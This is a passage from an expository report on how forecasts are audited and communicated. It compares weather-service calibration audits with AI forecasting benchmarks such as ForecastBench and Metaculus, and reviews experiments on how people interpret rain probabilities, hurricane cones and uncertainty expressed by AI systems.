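The National Weather Service was also biased, towards predicting too little rain. For the third day ahead in the warm season, it gave an average probability of 15.8%, but rain fell 21.9% of the time. Some of this gap may come from how the service displayed its forecasts. Its website left the space blank for a 0% chance and usually for 10% as well, and the auditors counted every blank as 0%. If half of all forecasts had been blanks that meant 10%, that alone would have lowered the average by five percentage points. Counting blanks as 0% was still reasonable, because most readers would have understood them that way.

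The first audit appeared in December 2008, as data collection for the second began. The Weather Channel's forecasts for eight and nine days ahead were still worse than the base rate over the following two years, so publishing the fault didn't get it fixed quickly.

Both audits are too old to show how accurate today's weather apps are, and no public audit of rain probabilities on a similar scale seems to have followed. Outside checks continue for other variables. ForecastWatch (2026), for example, ranks consumer forecasts for Europe up to 14 days ahead, but its combined ranking covers only temperature and wind.

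### What AI laboratories disclose

When a company releases a language model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities, risks and test results. System cards are the closest equivalent to a weather centre's scorecard and list of faults, but the survey of model reports mentioned earlier found no calibration figures for any major model up to GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6. Later cards may include them. A useful card would give the accuracy of answers at each level of stated confidence, separately for several kinds of task, and show how this had changed since the previous version.

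Outside evaluators can fill part of the gap. They can put questions to any model on sale, record its stated confidence and mark the answers, as ConfidenceBench did. They usually can't see a model's token probabilities or training data, and a company may change the model's settings after the test. If the questions are fixed, the model may also have seen the answers or may recognise that it is being tested.

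A language model cannot have memorised the answer to a question about the future. *AI forecasting in 2026* points out that several papers claiming that language models beat the best human forecasters had used questions that were already settled. Live tournaments are better evidence, and they come closest to weather forecasting because they produce dated probabilities and score them against events that everyone can observe.

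### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which continually compares AI forecasts with those of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. It uses two kinds of question. A program uses regularly updated statistics to write "dataset" questions, such as whether it will be warmer at a French weather station next week than this week. "Market" questions come from prediction platforms, where people bet on events or give probabilities for them.

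The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, and today's AI systems answer different ones. ForecastBench therefore adjusts each Brier score for the difficulty of the questions and converts the result to an index:

index = 100 × (1 − √adjusted Brier score)

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that the superforecasters had a Brier score, where lower is better, of about 0.039 on market questions in April 2026, compared with 0.059 for the best AI system.

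By July the gap had apparently closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were no longer statistically distinguishable from the superforecasters. On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI system had done before. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

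Failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. For Cassi, the p-value was 0.41, meaning a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance 41% of the time if the two were equally accurate. For the other two companies' systems, it was 0.14 to 0.16. The institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

The evidence is weaker on the human side of the comparison. *The copier line*, an outside analysis of ForecastBench's public files, shows that the superforecasters' market score rests on only 57 settled questions. A single 90% forecast for an event that didn't happen would have added 0.81/57, or 0.014, to their average Brier score, which is most of the gap reported in April.

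In the same analysis, the superforecasters' market index was 75.6 in August, which corresponds to an adjusted Brier score of 0.060. Their adjusted score in April was 0.039, and they had made no new forecasts since, so the change must have come from the adjustment for difficulty or from questions settled in the meantime. Because the adjustment also affects the AI systems' scores, readers can't safely compare figures from different months. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would make the comparison more reliable.

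Anyone can make this kind of criticism because ForecastBench publishes its forecasts and the history of its leaderboard. The analysis used 423,396 settled market forecasts from 572 entries. To discourage entrants from choosing only easy questions, ForecastBench requires them to answer 95% of all questions and enters a forecast of 50% for any they skip.

### The case against parity

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the institute's result. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the outcome, but some of its objections are sound. The 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. In earlier experiments, teams did consistently better than individuals.

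Good Judgment also asks whether AI systems are forecasting or copying. In an earlier ForecastBench analysis, GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. A system that repeats the market price can have an excellent Brier score without adding any information, much as The Weather Channel could issue fairly skilful forecasts without improving on the government's. The useful comparison is therefore with the market price when the forecast was made.

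The *Financial Times* compared superforecasters, the market and an AI system with safeguards against leaked outcomes on American interest-rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment, the superforecasters beat both the market and the AI system, which relied heavily on market data and did about as well as the market. Before the September 2025 rate cut, the superforecasters stayed at 100% while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system dipped below 90%. This improved their score very little, because a forecast of 90% has a Brier penalty of only 0.01 if the event happens. A handful of decisions is also too few to show whether such certainty is justified.

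Another objection comes from a respondent quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, who expected that with enough AI entries, one would eventually pass the human score by chance. If 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, there would be a 64% chance that at least one succeeded. This happened on a small scale in spring 2026. Four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard in March, but only one still did in April, after more questions had resolved.

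### Metaculus and fresh human forecasts

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of an old human baseline by having professional forecasters answer the same questions as the AI systems, or bots, each season. It compares the two teams by the logarithm of the probability each gave to what happened. A score of 0 means they did equally well, and a score of −20 means, roughly, that the bots gave the actual outcome four-fifths of the probability that the professionals gave it. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives these scores for the team of the ten best bots:

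| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The latest gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), but four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Adding weaker bots to the team didn't help, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1.

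Together with ForecastBench, these results make it likely that the best AI systems now forecast ordinary world events about as well as very good human forecasters. The Metaculus result is stronger evidence because its human forecasts are recent. Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, argued in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He changes his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), noting that AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest that August.

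### What a tournament rewards

Telling a language model how its forecasts will be scored has little effect on their accuracy. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested this on four models from 2024, using 100 ForecastBench questions. Prompts that explained the scoring rule, offered a tip or described high personal stakes changed the average Brier score by no more than 0.006, a difference that could have been due to chance. A public score is more likely to work by influencing how developers train and design a system.

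Forecasters may have reasons to exaggerate, even under a proper scoring rule. Suppose that 20 bots forecast five independent events, each with an 80% chance, and all give the honest 80%. A 21st bot gives 100% every time. There is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that all five events happen, in which case the 21st bot gets a perfect Brier score and wins outright. Its expected score is worse than the others' (0.20 versus 0.16), but exaggerating is the better strategy if only first place counts.

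Metaculus reduces this temptation by splitting a $50,000 prize pool among many entrants and by asking many questions. Its bots must also publish their reasoning with each forecast. Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed 15 prize-winning builders for *Programming Prescience* and found that many had tested their bots piecemeal and added complexity that didn't help. A season's questions take weeks or months to settle, so builders get much slower feedback than the rain forecasters of the 1960s did.

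### Can competitors share their records?

Most of the centres that contribute to TIGGE are public bodies, and they depend on one another's observations, whereas AI developers are rivals. A company that published every weakness in its model would help its competitors and might frighten its customers, so it may seem unrealistic to expect AI developers to be as open as weather services.

Commercial weather forecasting suggests that outsiders can do much of the checking using only what companies already show their customers. The Weather Channel and CustomWeather were rivals, but neither had to reveal its model because the auditors scored both using only their public forecasts and the government's rain records. Some AI companies also volunteer for outside scoring. Microsoft and NVIDIA have taken part in the AI Weather Quest, and xAI and Google DeepMind have entered ForecastBench. Both competitions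 accept anonymous entries, which makes a poor result less damaging but also lets a company keep it private.

Outside audits have limits. Bickel and Kim could measure The Weather Channel's errors on their own, but they needed Rose's help to explain them. Tournament results also apply only to the systems that enter, and the leading ones are mostly specialised forecasting systems rather than the chatbots most people use. Alexander estimated in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind.

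The larger difficulty is finding outcomes to check against. The government had already put a rain gauge near almost every place the auditors wanted to study, but there is no public record of whether a chatbot's answer about a contract or a rash was right. An outside evaluator has to pay experts to grade the answers, and doesn't know which questions people ask. The companies do, so the evaluator needs their cooperation to find out.

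## How the public reads weather probabilities

Even a calibrated forecast can mislead someone who misunderstands which event it describes. In the United States, the probability of rain is the chance of measurable rain at any given point in the forecast area during a stated period. Forecasts on television or in an app rarely explain this, so people have to guess. Psychologists have studied these guesses for about fifty years, and more recently have tested whether the numbers help people make decisions.

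### What a 30% chance of rain refers to

By the late 1970s, some meteorologists wanted to drop probabilities from public forecasts because surveys had shown that many people couldn't say what "30%" referred to. In *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (1980), Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues objected that, as far as they knew, none of those surveys had checked whether people understood forecasts without numbers any better. They tested both kinds of forecast on 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, most of them students.

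When the forecast gave a 30% probability, 39% of respondents correctly took it to mean rain at a particular point, while 56% thought it meant rain somewhere in the area. When the forecast was "precipitation is likely today", only 28% thought it meant rain at a particular point. The difference between 39% and 28% could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that numbers cause the confusion. Respondents had less trouble with the percentages themselves, with 90% answering one question about them correctly and 65% answering a harder one correctly. Most of the mistakes on the harder question came from people who expected a 20% event to happen exactly twice in ten occasions, rather than about twice.

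The chance of rain at one point can be much lower than the chance of rain somewhere in the surrounding area. Suppose a county has a 60% chance of showers, and any showers wet a random half of it. Each garden in the county then has a 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% chance of rain. Someone who reads the 30% as the chance of rain somewhere in the county will think that chance is half what it is.

In autumn 2002, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005, *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*) asked 750 people in five cities whether a 30% chance of rain tomorrow meant rain on 30% of days like tomorrow, for 30% of the time, or in 30% of the region. Meteorologists mean the first, which one young woman in Athens explained well: "If we had 100 lives, it would rain in 30 of these tomorrow." In New York, where the media had carried rain probabilities since 1965, about two-thirds of people chose this meaning. In Amsterdam,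 Berlin, Milan and Athens, only a fifth to a third did, and the most popular answer was 30% of the time.

People learned little from exposure alone. Respondents who had lived with rain probabilities for more of their lives were more likely to choose the right answer, but the correlation was only 0.2. It is also hard to learn from experience if the forecasts are biased, as The Weather Channel's low rain probabilities were. Official explanations could confuse people further. The Dutch weather institute's website described a chance of 30 to 70% as both "possible" and "in some places", which encourages people to read the percentage as the share of the country that will get rain.

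Experts misread these probabilities too. Ripberger, Bell and colleagues (2020) reviewed 327 studies for the US weather service in *Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities*. They describe the correct reading as rain "somewhere in the forecast area" on the stated percentage of days, the answer that Murphy and colleagues marked wrong.

The psychologists Juanchich and Sirota proposed explaining a 30% chance of rain as 30% of computer simulations predicting rain. They found that the vast majority of people choose the correct interpretation when it is worded this way. This wording is easier to understand, but it is accurate only for a raw ensemble, because post-processing can make the published chance quite different from the share of simulations that predict rain.

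### Whether the misreading matters

Gigerenzer and colleagues asked the same people how high the chance of rain would have to be for them to take an umbrella on an hour-long errand. The average was 56% among those who understood the forecast as a share of days, 54% among those who read it as a share of the time, and 51% among those who read it as a share of the region. On average, then, misreading the forecast would change what people did only when it was between about 51% and 56%.

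In an experiment by Susan Joslyn, a psychologist at the University of Washington, only 43% of students correctly answered "can't tell from this forecast", according to Live Science's *Rainy Weather Forecasts Misunderstood by Many*. Those who got it wrong were more likely to say they would wear a jacket or bring an umbrella, as though rain were certain. The University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009) describes people misreading the percentage as the share of the area or of the time that will have rain. Stating the chance of no rain as well, such as 30% rain and 70% no rain, reduced the errors.

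Carrying an umbrella unnecessarily is a minor inconvenience, but misreading a forecast can matter more in other decisions. A roofer who thinks "30%" means rain for 30% of the day will never open a roof on a day with that forecast, although seven in ten such days stay dry.

The meteorologist Tom Frame points out that the "share of the area" reading can come close to the right value. If every place in a region has a 30% chance of rain, an average of 30% of the region gets wet over many such days, but it is a mistake to expect that share every time.

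After surveying the American public, Morss, Demuth and Lazo (2008) concluded that using a forecast successfully might matter more than being able to define it. *Communicating Probability Forecasts* (Mylne, 2023), a review for the UK Met Office, takes a similar view. If they are right, giving people forecasts and seeing what they decide is a better test than asking them to define one.

### Decisions with and without a probability

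In LeClerc's 2014 thesis, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, which Joslyn supervised, 304 psychology students played the manager of a road maintenance company for 120 winter days. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a day. Not salting cost nothing unless the temperature fell to freezing, which brought a $6,000 penalty. Salting therefore saved money on average whenever the chance of freezing was above one in six, or about 17%. Students who did well received a few real dollars.

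Every student saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature. One group saw only that. Two groups also saw the chance of freezing, one as a percentage and the other as a number of "days like this" out of 100. A fourth group saw advice from a computer that applied the 17% rule. The forecasts were off by an average of 3.3°F on half the days and 6.5°F on the other half. The table shows the results for students who started with the more accurate forecasts. The avoidable loss is how much worse their decisions were, on average, than the best possible ones.

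| Forecast | Avoidable loss per day, accurate forecasts | Avoidable loss per day, inaccurate forecasts | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 | 2.1 |
| With advice | $127 | $459 | 2.2 |
| With a percentage | $91 | $355 | 2.6 |
| With a frequency | $89 | $320 | 2.8 |

Forecasts with probabilities reduced the avoidable loss by a third or slightly more, and students trusted them more. Neither the difference between percentages and frequencies nor the benefit of advice was large enough to distinguish from chance.

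Probabilities did not significantly improve decisions or trust among students who saw the inaccurate forecasts first. The early errors lowered their trust even after the forecasts became accurate, and stating the uncertainty didn't prevent this. These students gave the accurate forecasts an average trust rating of 2.4, compared with 2.9 from students who had seen the accurate forecasts first.

Probabilities also had a drawback close to the 17% threshold. When the chance of freezing was 17 to 23%, students who saw a percentage failed to salt 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who saw only a temperature. But they also salted far less often when the chance was 10 to 16% and salting wasn't worthwhile. Most of the 155 students who saw a probability in either form could tell a risky night from a safe one but didn't know how high the risk had to be to justify salting. Only two mentioned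 comparing the cost of salt with the penalty. Twenty of the students who saw percentages later described a cut-off for salting, which averaged 31%, nearly twice the optimal 17%.

Other experiments had mostly similar results. In Mark Roulston's earlier version of the road-salting game, which Mylne describes, players made more money if they knew how uncertain each day's temperature forecast was. They made no more when they were also given the probability of freezing. In a later experiment by Roulston and Todd Kaplan, students who saw the uncertainty picked the most probable outcome 85% of the time, compared with 68.5% for those who saw a single temperature. Most of the difference came from questions designed so that the extra information could change the answer.

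Students may be unusually comfortable with numbers, so the Met Office and its partners put a game online in which players ran an ice-cream business. More than 8,000 people played. Those who saw the chance of rain scored better on average than those who didn't, and the gap was largest against players who saw only a weather symbol, who greatly overestimated how likely rain was. People who choose to play a weather game aren't a random sample of the public either, but they are a much broader group than one university's students.

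Ripberger and colleagues found that nearly all the studies comparing probabilities with plain statements favoured probabilities, and they rated this as some of the best evidence in their review. The 2022 journal version, *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts*, keeps the conclusion that probabilities generally improve decisions if forecasters present them well. However, much of this evidence comes from games and surveys, in which nobody actually has to leave home. *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures* (2025), a review of earlier reviews, adds that understanding varies among scientific experts as well as the public, and that most of the research concerns health and comes from North America and Europe.

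### Words and numbers

Words such as "likely" have no fixed value, so readers supply their own, based partly on how serious the event would be. In an example from Ripberger and colleagues, someone who takes a "slight chance" of showers to mean 1 to 5% will probably take a "slight chance" of a hurricane to mean 10 to 15%. Mylne suggests that the base rate also affects interpretation. A 10% chance of a shower is low, but a 10% chance of a hurricane is perhaps a hundred times the usual figure.

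Two phrases for the same probability can also draw attention to different outcomes. If a hurricane has a 10% chance of hitting, "it is unlikely that the hurricane will hit" draws attention to the storm missing, while "there is a small chance that it will hit" draws attention to the damage. A forecaster may use "improbable" for a 10 to 20% chance, but people often understand it as closer to 1%.

The best-supported remedy is to put a number beside the word, as in "severe thunderstorms are possible (20% to 30% chance) this evening". Less numerate readers tend to rely on the word and more numerate readers on the number, so the combination serves both. When understanding the probability is especially important, Ripberger and colleagues recommend putting the number first or leaving out the word. They rated the research on words as weaker than the research on whether probabilities help.

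Their review also recommends stating the event in full. Their sample forecast gives a 2% chance of tornadoes, with the explanation that on 1 in 50 days like today, a tornado will occur within 25 miles of the reader. This wording leaves little doubt about the place or the kind of day, though it may sound clumsy.

The Met Office commissioned a study of British readers, with four focus groups of seven people and 60 interviews. According to Mylne, the clearest format was a weather symbol with the words "chance of" and a percentage. People understood "chance" and "risk" better than "confidence" and "uncertainty". Some thought a figure such as 73% implied too much precision and considered "1 in 10" a long-winded way to write 10%.

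Some of the advice on fractions has weaker evidence behind it. Ripberger and colleagues prefer "1 in 5" to "20 in 100", but in one study they cite, pregnant women who saw the "1 in X" form felt more at risk without understanding the risk any better. Making readers feel more at risk may help get their attention, but it doesn't improve communication if they were already worried enough.

Giving people a specific probability usually increases their trust, whereas a general disclaimer that forecasts are only estimates and nobody can know for sure can reduce it.

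A range can show the uncertainty in quantities such as temperature. In an experiment that Mylne reviews, students given upper and lower limits did better on average than those given a single temperature. They answered faster when they saw the limits on a graph than in a table, with no significant loss of accuracy. But many people are unsure whether values in the middle of a range are more likely than those near its ends.

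Medical researchers have had success with icon arrays, which show a risk such as 10% by colouring 10 of 100 small figures. The Met Office's *Why probability is the key to future weather forecasts* includes a similar idea, a row of ten weather symbols, some of which show rain. Adding such graphics for every kind of weather would soon fill a phone screen. A guide for American forecasters, *Tailoring Probabilistic Information to Community Needs*, warns that too much probability information can overwhelm people and advises fitting it to the audience.

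### A river forecast read as a limit

In 1997 the US weather service forecast that the Red River would crest at 49 feet at Grand Forks, North Dakota. The number clearly referred to the river's peak, but many people treated it as an upper limit and prepared for roughly that level. The river rose to about 54 feet, poured over the dikes and forced most of the city's residents to leave.

A river is about as likely to rise above a good best estimate as to fall short of it, so the estimate is not a maximum. How much higher it might rise depends on how wrong such forecasts usually are, which a single figure doesn't show. Suppose a town's dikes can hold back 52 feet of water and the forecast is 49 feet. If the errors of past forecasts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 feet, there is a 16% chance that the water will top the dikes. If the standard deviation is 5 feet, the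 chance is 27%, though the forecast is still 49 feet.

A more useful forecast would have given the chance that the river would rise above the dikes. Even that might not have saved Grand Forks. The students in LeClerc's game saw an explicit probability and still tended to ignore risks of about 20%.

### The hurricane cone

The US National Hurricane Center's cone, in use since 2002, shows the uncertainty in where the centre of a storm will go, but many people misunderstand what is uncertain. Forecasters draw a circle around each predicted position of the centre, and the cone encloses the circles. They size each circle using past forecast errors, so that the centre should be inside it about two-thirds of the time.

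Many people read the cone on a hurricane forecast map as the area in danger and wrongly assume that they are safe outside it. At any given time, the storm's centre has about a one-in-three chance of being outside the circle used to draw the cone for that time. Even when the centre stays inside the cone, damaging winds can reach places outside it. Suppose damaging winds reach 150 miles from the centre, the edge of the cone is 100 miles from the predicted track, and a town is 180 miles from the track. If the storm passes 50 miles to the town's side of the track, its centre stays inside the cone but comes within 130 miles of the town, so the town gets damaging winds.

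The cone's circles are based on past errors, so the cone also doesn't widen when today's ensemble members disagree more than usual. Every storm gets the same margin of error, which ensembles were supposed to replace.

The Hurricane Center has recently changed the cone map to add inland watches and warnings. Under the National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-27* (2026), the new version was due to become the official one on about 15 May 2026. People in a town outside the cone can now see on the same map that they are under a hurricane warning, which addresses the misreading more directly than another explanation of the cone would.

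The official case for the change rests on a 2025 trial. Ocean News' *National Hurricane Center to Issue New Forecast Cone Graphics* reports that the trial showed the new map helped inland communities understand and prepare for the wind danger. A controlled comparison of people's decisions with the old and new maps would be stronger evidence than an agency's account of its own trial.

*The 5 biggest updates from the National Hurricane Center you should know* describes a further redesign that replaces the circles with ellipses, which can separate errors in the storm's speed from errors in its direction. The new shapes would still show only where the storm's centre might go, but they would cover 90% of its possible paths. If errors were normally distributed and equally likely in every direction, going from two-thirds to 90% would make each circle about 45% wider. Fewer storms would leave the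 cone, but more people would be inside it and later see the storm miss them.

Forecasters can instead map the chance of dangerous wind at each place. WMO's *Beyond the Cone* (2026) describes efforts to extend probability forecasts of tropical cyclones to more countries. Its main example is Typhoon Haiyan, which killed more than 6,000 people in the Philippines in 2013. Forecasters could indicate the typhoon's likely path and strength but struggled to turn these into clear guidance for people on the coast.

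### A probability or a yes or no

Many users say they would rather get a decision than a probability distribution. LeClerc quotes Major General Michael Walsh of the US Army Corps of Engineers, who told meteorologists in 2013, "We need less data and more decision-level information." An Italian meteorologist told Gigerenzer and colleagues that the media turn forecasters' percentages into "it will rain" or "it will not rain".

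In a survey in Eugene, two-thirds of respondents found a numerical probability more useful than the alternatives, and a quarter preferred words. Mylne cites American research in which 70% of people preferred or would accept a forecast that included its uncertainty, while 7% preferred one without it. People also allow for uncertainty when forecasters leave it out. In LeClerc's game, the students who described a temperature cut-off most often chose 34°F, two degrees above freezing, apparently to allow for forecast error.

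People's preferences don't show what works, and the evidence on instructions is mixed. In LeClerc's game, advice alone was hardly better than a temperature alone, though students may have had little reason to trust an unexplained computer. People often disregard real evacuation orders too. When Hurricane Ike approached the Gulf Coast in 2008, 40% of residents ignored mandatory orders, even though officials had warned of "certain death". After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, only a third of the people interviewed in New York's lowest-lying zone said they had left. Some of those who stayed may have had no money or nowhere to go, so these cases don't show that a probability would have persuaded them.

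Part of the disagreement comes from having different users in mind. A general planning one operation can agree with forecasters in advance on what should trigger it, but the public uses the same forecast to make thousands of different decisions. In the Met Office's interviews, people cared far more about a 10% chance of snow if they were driving to the airport than if they were taking the train to work. A forecaster who says "no snow" instead of "10%" makes the driver's decision without knowing about the flight.

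Mylne concludes that doubts about public understanding are no reason to withhold probabilities. His job is to find uses for ensembles, so he isn't neutral, but the experiments support him on everyday forecasts. For emergencies, the best-supported choice seems to be an instruction with the reasons for it. In another study he reviews, people who saw the likelihood and severity of the weather as well as the warning's colour made better decisions than people who saw only the colour, though they still gave the colour more weight than the other information.

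### When the forecast changes

Someone planning a Saturday wedding may see five forecasts for that day during the week. If the forecasts keep changing, the person may conclude that the forecasters don't know what they are doing.

Yes-or-no forecasts make this worse. Suppose the forecast chance of rain on Saturday is 47% on Monday, then 53%, 46% and 55% over the next three days. A forecaster who announces rain whenever the chance is above 50% will switch between dry and wet every day, even though the probability has barely changed.

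People also react to how a forecast has changed. Ripberger and colleagues describe a "trend effect", in which a forecast of moderate risk worries people more after a low forecast than after a high one. The couple should make the same plans at 40% either way, because the latest forecast already takes the earlier information into account.

Messori, Jewson and Scher (2025), in *Communicating uncertainty in weather forecasts*, suggest telling people how often a newer forecast is better than an older one. In their invented example, a forecast of heavy rain made one day ahead is better nine times out of ten than one made five days ahead, so a user can safely ignore the older one. Between forecasts made nine and eight days ahead, the newer one might be better only slightly more than half the time. The older one would still be useful, which is why lagged ensembles include older forecasts.

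Forecasters could make their forecasts look steadier by changing them gradually, but this would be less honest. If a forecaster says 30% today and expects to say 50% tomorrow, the right figure today is 50%. Good probabilities change, sometimes by a lot, but nobody should be able to predict the direction.

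## How people read uncertainty stated by AI systems

A weather forecast usually reaches the public as a number or a symbol, whereas a chatbot's answer tends to be several paragraphs of fluent text. Few chatbots attach a probability unless the user asks for one, so readers have to judge from the text how likely the answer is to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well readers do this.

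### Judging an answer by its explanation

The researchers showed 122 people in the United States answers from three language models, each with the model's explanation. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. Each participant estimated the probability that each of 40 answers was right. Participants did not see the model's internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from its token probabilities. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which would be 50% for guessing.

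| Model | Model's internal confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM2 | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 59% |

The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but readers received hardly any of that information. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions, possibly in part because they expected an easier mix. The researchers had picked questions covering a wide range of internal confidence, so the models were right only 50 to 63% of the time.

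In a second experiment, another 179 people read explanations that opened with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers were more confident when the phrase expressed more certainty and when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations did not help them spot wrong answers.

The researchers then looked only at the cases in which the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence. Readers were better calibrated in these cases and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate, because most of them didn't know enough to correct an answer they doubted. Across the exam experiments, participants who rejected the model's answer were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Palmer objected to warning people only that a forecast was unreliable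 for the same reason.

### Where the doubt gets lost

When someone trusts a wrong answer, the fault may lie in the model, the text or the reader. The model's internal confidence may be as high for wrong answers as for right ones. It may be lower for wrong answers, but the text may not show this. Or the text may express the right amount of doubt and the reader may discount it. Better training might fix the first problem, but it wouldn't help a reader who skips the caveats.

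Researchers can tell these failures apart by measuring confidence at each stage. They can measure the model's internal confidence using token probabilities or repeated answers to the same question. To measure the confidence expressed in the text, they can ask a separate group of people how confident each phrase sounds, without asking whether the answer is right. They can also ask users how much they trust the answer. The figures in this table are invented and again show how well each measure separates right answers from wrong ones.

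| Measure | Poor signal | Doubt missing from the text | Doubt discounted by the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal confidence | 55% | 75% | 75% |
| Wording alone | 55% | 55% | 75% |
| User's confidence | 55% | 55% | 55% |

An experiment that tested only users would find 55% in every case, so it couldn't identify the cause. Steyvers and colleagues measured the first and last rows, and their second experiment helps estimate the middle one. Readers responded when the text expressed doubt, so the text was probably the main problem in the first experiment.

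Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, found a clearer case of doubt disappearing from text, because human authors had expressed the doubt in the original documents. They marked 9,184 expressions of uncertainty in 1,200 clinical documents and tested three language models on them. The models often kept fewer than half of these expressions. If a summary turns "possible pneumonia" into "pneumonia", the next doctor may not order the test that would have confirmed or ruled it out.

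Asking a model to express doubt can also make its token probabilities less well calibrated. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, tested 23 open models in seven languages on multiple-choice questions. The token probabilities had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.11 when the models only chose an option, and 0.28 when they also had to put their confidence into words. When some of the models answered without options to choose from, token probabilities and wording were both badly calibrated, with ECEs of 0.54 and 0.49, so better wording alone would not have helped much. The largest of these models had 32 billion parameters, so leading commercial models may do better.

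The same researchers asked native speakers what range of confidence various phrases conveyed. The average range was 22 to 29 percentage points wide, depending on the language. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the most doubtful phrases than speakers of the other languages did. A language model wrote the phrases separately in each language, so the phrases themselves may also have differed in meaning. Either way, a company can't assume a hedge it tested in English will convey the same probability in Hindi.

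Showing that a model has a poor internal signal is harder than it may seem. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) describes a test that adds hints of ambiguity or missing information to a clinical question without changing the clinical facts, the options or the right answer. If a model still answers just as many questions correctly, its confidence should stay the same, even though this may look like overconfidence. The test therefore has to compare the change in confidence with the change in accuracy.

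### What hedges do to decisions

An earlier experiment, whose methods later researchers adapted, tested hedges on 404 people answering eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw an AI search engine's answers, half of which were wrong. For one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another group, the hedges were impersonal, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems".

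| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 81% | 64% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 75% | 73% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% |
| No AI | 58% | 74% |

Only the first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference compared with an AI that didn't hedge. They brought people's accuracy back to about what it was without AI.

The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was wrong. People in the first-person group did about equally well on hedged and unhedged answers, so the hedges seem to have made them more careful in general rather than helping them find the mistakes.

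More detailed displays of uncertainty did not improve on this. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave similar questions to 192 people who had degrees but did not work in medicine. One group saw no measure of uncertainty. The others saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words, with darker red for words the model had been less likely to choose. None of the displays made people more accurate.

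The shading increased agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Agreement rose by about six points on both right and wrong answers, and since half of the answers were wrong, the gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out. Step-by-step scores led people to check answers less. They clicked on a source for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty, and searched the web less. The researchers suggest that the scores made people feel able to judge the answer without outside help.

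This experiment can't show whether readers ignored useful information or the scores gave them little to use. The scores came from GPT-4o mini, and the researchers deliberately didn't select answers for which the scores were good. Repeating the experiment with scores already known to separate right answers from wrong ones would help settle the question.

### Doctors and citations

A good uncertainty signal should be more useful to professionals, because they can often replace a wrong answer with a right one. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone and could change each answer after seeing one from CORA, an AI system that searches medical literature and cites its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the doctors corrected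 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

The doctors also judged whether each cited source supported CORA's answer. The instructions repeatedly told them to judge this separately from whether the answer was correct.

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
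| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The doctors had good reason to consider the sources. On questions that three doctors rated, CORA was right 93% of the time when most of them thought the sources supported its answer, and 66% otherwise. But an accurate source can still lead to a wrong answer, for example if it describes a different kind of patient. When a source seemed to support a wrong answer, doctors who had been right gave up their own answer in 15 of 23 cases.

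That finding is based on only 48 decisions in which the doctor was right and CORA was wrong. The causation could also be reversed, because a doctor already persuaded by CORA might be more willing to see support in its sources. An experiment that randomly showed or hid the citations would test this.

### What "90% confident" refers to

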